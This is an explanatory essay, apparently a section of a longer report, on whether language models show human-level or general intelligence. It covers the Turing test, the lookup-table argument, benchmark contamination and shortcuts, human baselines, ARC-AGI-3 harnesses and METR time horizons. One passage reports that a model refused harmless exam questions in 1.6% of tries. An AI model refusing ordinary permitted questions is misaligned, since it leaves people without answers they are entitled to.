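Turing meant his test to replace the question "Can machines think?" In the standard version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and has to say which is the person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (not the Bergen of the Nature article) ran this test with modern systems. They first released their paper as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (March 2025), then released a longer version as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026).

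Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight games, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator chatted with two witnesses at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, in messages of at most 300 characters, then decided which one was human and gave a reason. They analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

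The machine witnesses were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. GPT-4o always received a minimal prompt, which told it that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules of the game and some recent news. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa received this prompt in some games. In others they received a "persona" prompt, which also told them to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. The software delayed every machine's replies to mimic typing.

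| Machine witness | Chosen as the human, all games | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa, minimal prompt | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 21% | 17% | 25% |

A machine passes if interrogators do no better than chance at telling it from a person, so it is enough for them to choose it as the human about 50% of the time. Interrogators who guessed at random would also produce that rate. The test included ELIZA to rule this out, and interrogators spotted it most of the time, so they were paying some attention. They chose GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than the real person, which is more than a pass requires. In a later study with 15-minute conversations, interrogators chose GPT-5 (GPT-4.5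 was no longer available) in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

This is good evidence that the models can imitate a person in a short chat, but weaker evidence about their intelligence. In the table, GPT-4.5 was judged human half as often with the minimal prompt as with the persona, even though it knew as much and reasoned as well. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it can write programs and translate novels and ELIZA can do neither. Since the test ranks those two together, it is measuring something other than intelligence.

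In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human, so a machine could lose by knowing too much. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. Benjamin Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". He and Jones qualify this by noting that it measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, so a machine can beat real people at it.

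They also defend the result against the charge that it came from superficial tricks, because a model has to seem more human than the real person in the other window, and slang alone won't do that. This is a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 converses well, which is all the lowest tier of evidence in the Nature article requires. The argument for general intelligence has to rest mainly on the expert tier.

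### The lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass any conversational test without thinking. Suppose that programmers have written down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When the interrogator types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and sends the next line. After each later message, it finds a conversation that begins with everything said so far and again sends the next line. Block argued that because the machine only looks up its replies, any intelligence in them belongs to the programmers.

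Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, used the lookup table to argue against Chen and colleagues in the comments on Daily Nous. They had started from a common informal definition, that a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Maudlin wrote that a big enough table could do any task that consists of typed questions and answers, but nobody would call it intelligent. He concluded that the proposal fails as a definition and even as a criterion.

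The usual reply is that the table is impossible to build. Jones and Bergen limited each message to 300 characters. Claude Shannon estimated that each letter of English text carries only about one bit of information, because English is predictable. At that rate, there are roughly $2^{300}$, or $2 \times 10^{90}$, plausible messages of full length, but only about $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. Even if each message took up only one atom, the table could not hold every plausible opening message from the interrogator.

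Maudlin thinks this is true but beside the point, because the table was only meant to show that a system can produce good output without being intelligent. He is right if good output is supposed to define intelligence, since a definition has to hold in every possible case. But the table's size matters a great deal if intelligence is inferred as the best explanation of good output. Rain is the better explanation for a wet street, even though someone could have hosed down the whole city. Block's table is like the hosing, a possible cause of good output, but it isn't what produces ChatGPT's answers. Maudlin adds that language models prove that an unintelligent system with mostly good output can be much smaller than the universe. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

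The table is more useful for separating views that people often confuse. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three accounts of understanding. Behaviourists require competent behaviour, functionalists require the right organisation of internal states, and those who hold a "grounding" view require those states to be connected to perception or action. The table behaves competently but lacks the right internal organisation, so a behaviourist has to call it intelligent, while a functionalist need not.

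In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) attributes functionalism to Chen and colleagues. But he describes the view that a machine which consistently behaves as if it were intelligent *is* intelligent, which is behaviourism in Nguyen's terms. The label matters in practice because a functionalist can deny that the table is intelligent and wait to see what researchers find inside a language model. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) cites work in which researchers traced a model's internal computations and found signs that it plans before it writes.

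### Whether it matters how a system was built

Maudlin has another argument, which does not depend on the table. In a grocery shop he can tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant. If he learned that many people had been making imitation fruit and that the shop might stock it, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, he argues, when we judge people by their behaviour, we already know that they have human brains and no hidden phone. That knowledge is part of the evidence, and leaving it out to be fair to machines would be bad reasoning.

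A little probability makes the point more exact. Suppose that someone either has an ability or lacks it, and then passes a test. The odds change as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{has it} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{lacks it} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{has it})}{P(\text{lacks it})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{has it})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{lacks it})}$$

Take even odds beforehand, and say that 90% of those who have the ability pass, as do 10% of those who lack it. A pass then raises the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. Now suppose that the candidates come from a group with other ways of succeeding, so that 60% of those who lack the ability pass too. The same result on the same test raises the odds only to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. (The figures are invented.)

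So "the same standard" in the third premise could mean the same rule of inference, which Maudlin and Chen can both accept. It could also mean that the same test result must always support the same conclusion, but that is false for people as well as machines. An exam board treats a perfect paper differently once it learns that the questions had been sold the night before. Critics will sometimes hold machines to a higher standard out of "anthropocentric bias", but a difference in conclusions doesn't establish that they have.

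Maudlin goes further than his analogy. When another commenter asked whether any performance, however good, could persuade him that a very unhuman system was intelligent, he said that output alone never could. In the analogy, a shopper who suspects a fruit is fake can cut it open, and would believe what she found. That gives a reason to study the inside of AI models as well as their answers.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) makes the strongest claim about why a system's origins matter. He argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do, but we can already explain what a language model does, because engineers built it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from statistics. In his view, to establish AGI, someone would have to show behaviour that this mechanism cannot fully account for.

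No computer program could meet that condition, because everything a program does follows from its code and data. Yet Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle. The condition also implies that people would no longer count as intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained the brain, even though their abilities would be unchanged. "Predicts the next token" describes what a model produces and how developers began its training. It doesn't explain what the network computes to produce each token, just as "it helps an animal survive" doesn't explain how an eye works. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers had built very capable systems without understanding "why we were successful". Vannacci replies, correctly, that a complex system is not necessarily mysterious, but the explanation he calls sufficient is still missing most of its steps.

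Only the more modest point in his letter's formula still holds. These models were trained on a large part of everything people have written, so imitation is a serious alternative explanation for a model's fluent essay on grief, though not for a ten-year-old's.

A second published reply came from Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus, who posted a longer version of it, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. Their best example is an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still tended to give confident verdicts.

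Chen and colleagues can answer that intelligence need not work the human way, and a different process is indeed not a fault in itself. This difference matters because it predicts where the models will go wrong, namely in uncertain cases with high stakes. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that behavioural similarity gives no insight into the underlying process, but the researchers found this difference by studying behaviour, looking at confidence as well as final answers. The experiment therefore supports making tests more thorough, but it does not support Maudlin's view that no test of output could ever be enough.

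### Autonomy, embodiment and learning efficiency

Other critics accept behaviour as evidence of intelligence but object that language models do not form independent goals. Chen and colleagues agree that they do not, and that even coding agents usually act only when a user sets them a task, but argue that intelligence does not require autonomy. They compare the models to an Oracle of Delphi that gives accurate answers when asked and otherwise does nothing. They add that autonomy matters for moral responsibility, and that people confuse autonomy with intelligence because humans have both.

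Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, thought this argument was hasty. He found it plausible that a *generally* intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations, and wrote that the Oracle shows at most that something can be intelligent without that ability. A contributor to Leiter Reports explained the requirement by arguing that an open-ended situation has no specified task, so someone has to work out what is worth doing. If the user always does this, the contributor argued, that part of the intelligence belongs to the user.

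The models' failure to set their own goals is a good objection to the claim that they match people across the board, since choosing what to work on is one of the harder things people do. It is a weaker objection to the claim that they are intelligent at all. A retired engineer who never starts a project but can solve any problem that visitors bring her is still intelligent. Another contributor thought the gap exists largely because companies do not want products with unpredictable aims of their own, and pointed to experimental agents that do generate their own goals. If that is right, the objection applies to particular products and may not apply to the next one.

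Chen and colleagues reject the objection that intelligence requires a body, which they consider a bias that people apply only to AI. They argue that people would attribute intelligence to an alien that communicated only by radio, or to a brain kept alive in a vat. Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence.

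Few critics think that intelligence requires moving about, which is the view these examples count against. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* argues that later abstract reasoning builds on touch, movement and shared attention in infancy. Hawking had all three as an infant and, as Conner noted, remained an embodied person, so his case cannot show that a mind could do without them.

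Brian Leiter, who runs Leiter Reports, gave a more concrete version. He said language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges because they learn from written opinions. Judges sometimes decide for reasons of policy or politics and then write an opinion that cites only legal doctrine, so models can't learn the real reasons from the opinions. One reader answered, "That seems like a consequence of ignorance, not unintelligence," and the reader is right on most of the definitions already discussed. A brilliant foreigner who knew the courts only from their published opinions would make the same mistake. But the example still shows a gap in what the models can do, and anyone who defines general intelligence by tasks has to count that gap.

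The third complaint is that children learn words and concepts from a few examples, while language models need enormous amounts of text. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took one year. That is true of chess, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent, and Chen and colleagues assume otherwise without arguing for it.

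The Nature article defines AGI by the cognitive tasks that humans can do, but when critics point to human tasks that involve the body, it calls their demand anthropocentric. Daniel Story, another philosopher, objected that the definition was anthropocentric from the start. The disembodied alien may well be intelligent and still not have AGI as the article defines it.

They have two possible defences. The first is that the definition covers only *cognitive* tasks, and moving a limb is not one. This works for strength and speed, but it is hard to see how packing a car boot or learning a dance step involves no cognition. The second and better defence is that their considered definition requires sufficient breadth and depth, and contains no list of human tasks. The alien meets that definition, and a language model might too. However, this defence weakens the conclusion. A system could have sufficient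 breadth and depth and still be unable to do many things that any adult can do, so "generally intelligent" no longer implies "able to do almost everything a person can", which is how many readers will understand a headline about human-level intelligence.

### From a score to an ability

The expert tier consists largely of results on exams and benchmarks, so the argument also depends on their construct validity, in particular on whether correct answers show the ability being tested. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), most AI researchers assume they do and report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, so that a model that does well on a set of mathematics problems is said to "have" mathematical reasoning.

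One way for the step to fail is contamination, which means that the test questions and their answers were in the training data. If a share $c$ of the questions has leaked and the model has memorised all of them, and it can really solve a share $p$ of questions of this kind, its expected score is

$$s = c + (1 - c)\,p$$

Suppose 40% of a test's questions have leaked into a model's training data, and the model answers all of those correctly. If it can solve half of such questions without having seen them, it scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. A model that has seen none of the questions but can solve 70% of them gets the same score. Only new questions will distinguish the two models, and on those the contaminated model should drop to about 50%. Developers can cause this unintentionally, because they collect training text from all over the internet, where benchmarks are also posted. Some benchmark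 makers therefore keep their questions secret, but outsiders then cannot easily judge what the questions test, as a contributor to Leiter Reports remarked.

Another problem is shortcuts, which are patterns that lead to the right answers without the intended ability. New questions of the same kind won't expose them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical tests on which models stayed accurate after researchers had removed key information from the questions. If a model correctly answers a question about what a scan shows without seeing the scan, it must be using something else, perhaps the wording or how common each diagnosis is. They also mention a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, including photographs they had never seen. Contamination can't explain this, because the pigeons had not memorised the new photographs, but few would conclude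 that a pigeon has our concept of a person. To detect a shortcut, testers have to change the questions so that the pattern no longer works but the correct answer stays the same, or remove the information needed to solve them as intended.

Training to the test can make scores misleading even when no test questions have leaked. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A vocabulary test of fifty words can represent the thousands of words a pupil knows, as long as nobody teaches those fifty. Drilling them raises the score a lot but adds very little to the pupil's vocabulary. AI developers compete on published benchmarks, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that developers increasingly train on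 benchmark material or synthetic data that closely resembles it.

Salvaggio calls it circular to build a system with a test and then evaluate it with the same test. That is too strong when the test is the job itself. If a program is meant to sort invoices and does so, it doesn't matter that its developers trained it on that task. Circularity becomes a problem when the test is a small sample meant to represent something much larger, and general intelligence is among the broadest things a test can sample.

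These faults are common. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from the research literature on language technology and machine learning. About half of the articles discussed whether their benchmark was valid, and nearly all had a weakness in at least one area, such as how they defined the ability, chose the tasks, scored them or interpreted the scores. The review can miss benchmarks that companies release without peer review. The reviewers also used a language model for the first round of screening, and few people read each paper. Because the review examined how researchers design and report benchmarks, it doesn't show how much a particular model's score overstates its ability.

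Chen and colleagues answer doubts about single tests by arguing that no one test is decisive but evidence accumulates. That is true if the tests can go wrong independently. Ten newspaper reports of the same event are strong evidence if each paper sent its own reporter, but much weaker if all ten copied one agency. Ten public benchmarks may likewise share a single fault if the model's developers had access to all of them. Different kinds of evidence are more convincing, such as new questions, altered versions of old ones, long tasks in real workplaces, and studies of what happens inside the model.

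Solving an open problem seems to be the cleanest evidence of intelligence, provided the problem really is open, because there is no existing answer to leak. According to a paper quoted on Leiter Reports, researchers had found by early 2026 that AI-assisted solutions to four supposedly open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős were already in the literature. The systems may well have found those solutions independently, but the results cannot rule out that they had read them. Famous conjectures are safer, since somebody would have noticed an earlier proof.

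## What "human-level" compares: people, tasks and conditions

A good test can show what an AI system is able to do, but calling that ability "human-level" also requires a comparison with people. The comparison is incomplete until the speaker specifies which people (the reference group), which tasks, what conditions (time, tools, cost and instructions), how often the system has to succeed, and exactly which system took the test.

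Suppose a system answers 70% of the questions on a law exam correctly. A sample of ordinary adults has a median score of 60%, law graduates average 75% and specialists average 90% (all invented figures). One newspaper can report that the system beats most people at law, another that it trails law graduates, and a third that it is far below specialists. All three are correct. But if the headlines are shortened to "AI reaches human level in law" and "AI still below human level in law", they contradict each other because they omit which humans the system was compared with.

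### Which people, on which tasks

The companies' definitions of AGI have the same gap. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that "human" in the wording of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random or an average over all humanity. Some discussions seem to compare one system with many people together. The choice matters because the best person at chess is not the best person at surgery, so a system that had to equal the best person at every task would need to do something no human can.

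Comparing a system with the pooled results of a group of people can also mislead. ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle benchmark that preceded ARC-AGI-3, has a human result of 100%. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. This is good evidence that the puzzles are fair to people without training, but it does not mean that a typical person solves them all. If ten people had tried each puzzle and exactly two had succeeded every time, the average person would have scored 20% and the human result would still have been 100%. A system that scored 60% would then have three times the average person's score but still be well below the human result.

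The choice of tasks can reverse a comparison even when the people stay the same. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of short questions that most people find easy and that at least one AI model had got wrong, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. People were most accurate on questions about images (84%) and least accurate on questions about arithmetic and following rules (76%). The models showed the opposite pattern, scoring 83% on images and 98% on arithmetic and rules. The people had answered a larger, unfiltered set of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. The reversal also appeared in finer categories, where people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

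With such a pattern, the mix of questions can decide who scores higher, as the weights did in Legg and Hutter's formula. Suppose a model scores 98% on text questions and 80% on image questions, and a person scores 85% and 95%. If three quarters of the questions are text, the model scores 93.5% overall and the person 87.5%. If three quarters are images, the model scores 84.5% and the person 92.5%.

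### How to measure the people

A human baseline is the reference group's measured performance on the same tasks the machine attempts. Measuring it requires as much care as testing the machine, because an error in either measurement affects the comparison equally.

The people sampled have to come from the group that the claim names. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, people recruited online took LLaMa for the human far more often than undergraduates did, so using only one of these groups would have changed the result. The sample also has to be large enough. If individual scores typically differ from the average by 15 points, the average of $n$ people has a standard error of $15/\sqrt{n}$ points, which is 7.5 points for four people and 1.5 for a hundred. With four people, a measured average of 60% is weak evidence that the true average is below 70%.

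The questions are a sample too. If they represent a larger pool, a system that scores 70% on 100 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way. In the law example, that margin is too wide to establish that the system does worse than graduates, who score 75%. With 1,000 questions, the margin would shrink to about 3 points.

Participants also have to try. Suppose nine in ten participants would average 70% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and the tenth clicks at random to collect the fee. The group's average falls to 65.5%, so a system that scores 68% appears to beat people even though it scores below the average of those who tried. The ARC Prize Foundation tried to prevent this by paying the people who tested ARC-AGI-3 a $5 bonus for each game they completed, on top of $115 for a 90-minute session, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

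Finally, people and machines should get the same instructions and tools. Kelly and colleagues let people use pen and paper but not calculators, web search or AI, because the models had no tools. They also excluded anyone who had written or reviewed the question. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a similar rule at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI.

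In practice, the human figures for these benchmarks differ in what they measure:

| Benchmark | People | What the human figure means |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2 to 10 members of the public per puzzle | At least two people solved every puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3 | About 500 members of the public | Median number of actions among people who finished a level |
| Humanity's First Exam | Four people per original question | Share of answers that were right, on the questions kept |
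| METR's time horizon | Usually about four attempts per task, by professionals | Average time of the successful attempts |

All four figures leave out some human failures. The ARC-AGI-3 baseline, for example, is the median number of actions among people who finished a level. If five of nine players finish in 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 actions and the other four give up, the baseline is 40. If the four who gave up are ranked below everyone who finished, the middle player of the nine is the one who needed 60 actions. A machine that needs 50 actions therefore beats the middle player but misses the baseline.

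Humanity's First Exam has a less obvious version of the problem. People answered 80.3% of the 315 candidate questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people had answered correctly, along with others that were ambiguous or faulty. Accuracy on the remaining 136 original questions was 90.8%, but part of that rise is luck. If each person has a 75% chance of answering a question correctly, chance determines whether at least three of four do so and the question is kept. When it is kept, its measured accuracy averages about 86%. Four new people answering the same questions would probably score somewhat below 90.8%.

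METR's scale is in time, so omitting failed human attempts makes people look faster. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that including them raised the models' results by 28 to 47%. In all four benchmarks, the omission makes the human standard somewhat harder for a machine to meet. METR identifies an error in the other direction. Its contractors start each task without knowing the code, like a new hire, and a professional who already knew it would probably be faster.

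Small samples weaken some conclusions more than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of METR's tasks had no usable human time, so an expert supplied a value. ErnestScribbler estimated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the models' results by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time of those results changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore much better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how it compares with a professional today.

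### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

A player in ARC-AGI-3 enters a turn-based game with no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it needs. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on unpublished games, using two harnesses. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra received all the information it needed but carried forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, kept the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and used OpenAI's software to compress long histories.

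| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best-known scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the harness. The harness adds 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting hardly changes the score. The adapter also cost less at every setting, so its advantage does not come from spending more on computation.

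The introduction to OpenAI's launch post gives only the more flattering score, 99.9%, but that doesn't make 62.7% the true one. The standard harness is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models because it tests them under the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It treats a model's performance with its own company's software as a separate question, and now reports both results. For comparing Astra with people, there is a stronger case for the adapter. The human testers had no scratchpad, but they could remember what they had been thinking earlier in a game without first deciding to write it down.

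The claim of human parity also depends on the adapter. With it, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Someone who insists on the standard harness can accept these numbers and still say Astra has not matched people on ARC-AGI-3.

ARC Prize also tried a third arrangement, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run code. For a maze with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. The human testers had no such tools, and ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A fair comparison would let the testers write and run code too, but that would change the reference group to programmers.

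Cost comparisons with humans need as much detail as performance comparisons, because human cost can be measured in different ways. Dividing the session fee by about nine attempts gives $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize also estimated the energy a human brain uses and priced it as electricity, which came to less than a tenth of a cent per game. The first figure is about 19,000 times the second. The fee is relevant to anyone deciding whom to hire, while the energy is relevant to a theory of efficient intelligence.

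Claims can also be too vague about which system they describe, and achievements by two systems from the same company do not show that one system can do both. Around the time of the claims about Astra, OpenAI announced a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. AGI Society noted that a more capable internal model had produced the proof and that Astra was used only to formalise and verify it.

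### One success and many

A person who relies on a system for a long job needs it to succeed repeatedly. If it succeeds on each of $n$ independent tasks with probability $p$, it completes all of them with probability $p^n$. At 90% per task, ten in a row gives

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

so the system finishes the whole sequence only about 35% of the time. To finish ten in a row 90% of the time, it would have to succeed on nearly 99% of single tasks. The same arithmetic applies to a person who is right 90% of the time. Long jobs favour people only if they make fewer mistakes or are better at noticing and repairing them, which happens often in real work and never in the formula.

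Humanity's First Exam measures this kind of reliability. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times on each model and calculated how often the model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. The five best models got 96 to 98% of questions right on a single try. On the stricter measure they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The stricter measure also widened small differences between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be correct.

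Still, the decline is much smaller than the formula predicts. Gemini 4 Carbon was right 95.6% of the time on single tries. If tries were independent, all 16 would succeed only 49% of the time, but the actual figure was 80.5%. Tries are not independent because a model that answers a question correctly once will usually do so again, and it fails some questions every time. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Users can learn to avoid questions that a model always fails, but they can't tell when it will fail a question that it sometimes gets right.

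What counts as a failure also affects the result. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of tries, and Kelly and colleagues marked these refusals as wrong because the questions are harmless. Marking them as correct would raise the model's strict score from 63.0% to 67.4%. Marking refusals as wrong is reasonable if the user needs an answer, but a refusal is less dangerous than a confident mistake.

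The experiment cannot show whether 85.8% falls short of human reliability, because people answered only the original question in each family, and each person answered it once. Their accuracy was 90.8%, which is lower than the best models' accuracy on a single try. If a person had an independent 90.8% chance of answering each of the four questions correctly, and always repeated the same answers, they would get all four right in 68% of the families. This is a rough estimate, since careful people would do better than careless ones and might catch their slips if the stakes were higher. But it suggests that the models' failures on easy questions look worse than human failures partly because nobody tested the humans as strictly. Whatever a person would have scored, the failures are still a good reason not to leave a model unsupervised on a job where one error could have serious consequences.

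METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a chosen level of reliability. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled professional, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts 80%. Both are given in human working time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may take only a few minutes to finish a task that takes a professional two hours.

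For GPT-5, a model from August 2025, METR's 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to METR's figures as relayed by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The same model on the same tasks thus has two horizons that differ by a factor of about five and a half. METR's curve has the form

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $\alpha$ reflects the model's ability and $\beta$ says how quickly its odds fall with each doubling of the time. The two horizons give $\beta \approx 0.56$. Following the curve further, GPT-5 would reach 90% reliability on tasks of about nine minutes and 99% on tasks of about half a minute.

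METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take a great many tasks that last only seconds, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. The curve may also have the wrong shape for short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls in this range, where a small change in the success rate can move the horizon by many minutes. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

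A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time on average, but its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Knowing which of these groups a task belonged to would give a far better forecast than the horizon does.

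Newer models have exceeded the range these tasks can measure reliably. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but did not take the number literally. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Adding tasks helps, but it also changes the results. When METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, horizons for the same models shifted, mostly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs.

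In November 2026, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) moved to much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress remained exponential where software can check the answer. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and the models judged philosophical arguments worse than people did. A model can have a time horizon of many hours on programming tasks and still fail in both of these ways, so it is misleading to call the time horizon the length of job that AI can do.

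### Whether "human-level" names a property of a system

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" fails as a definition for two reasons. First, people differ in ability, upbringing, education and access to tools, so there is no standard human to compare a machine with. Second, even an agreed standard human would not be general in any formal sense. People are adapted to a particular range of tasks. They fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a machine, and they understand a hint in conversation only because of long experience with other people. Majumdar concludes that the phrase expresses a sociological comparison rather than a formal property.

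This is right about the unqualified phrase, but a comparison can be useful without being a formal property. James Watt sold steam engines by comparing them with horses. Horses vary in strength, and they are adapted to grassland, not to pumping water out of mines. But once engineers had fixed a figure for one horsepower, a mine owner could use it to work out how many horses an engine would replace. The figure covered a single kind of work, and people did not take it to mean that a ten-horsepower engine could do everything ten horses can.

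In Majumdar's framework, a claim about AGI has no definite meaning, and so cannot be true or false, until it specifies a set of tasks, the probability of encountering each one, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, computation and tools. The framework also allows a definite comparison with people if the claim adds a reference group measured on the same tasks within a comparable budget.

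Majumdar raises a harder problem by proving that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as an AGI. How much this matters depends on the kind of change. Replacing 1% of the tasks in a test can move the average score by at most one percentage point. That can turn a pass into a fail for a system close to the threshold, but anyone who sees the score as well as the verdict will know how little has changed.

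Changing every task slightly is more serious, because the effect has no such limit. In one family of four spatial questions in Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed that variant in 78 of 108 tries, but failed the other three only 11 times in total. The reviewers had checked that all four followed the same logic. A benchmark with only that variant would have made the models look incompetent at a skill they mostly have, and one without it would have hidden the weakness. People may have similar blind spots, but Kelly and colleagues did not test people on the variants. Testing both people and AI systems on several versions of each task would show whether a system's advantage over people survives small changes.

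## What "general" requires when abilities are uneven

Anyone who calls an AI system general is making a claim about many more tasks than a test covers, even if the test compares the system carefully with people. The claim is harder to judge because AI systems' abilities are so uneven. A model that solves olympiad problems may still miscount the steaming mugs in a picture, so someone has to decide how much such failures matter.

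### Breadth and level of performance

How many kinds of task a system can do is a separate question from how well it does them. Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, built this distinction into a framework called Levels of AGI. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, rate each system on both. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance has six levels:

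| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | People doing small online jobs |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
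| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

Deep Blue is three levels above the 2023 version of ChatGPT in performance but far narrower, and the framework does not rank either one higher overall. The rating does not depend on consciousness, humanlike reasoning or actual use in the economy.

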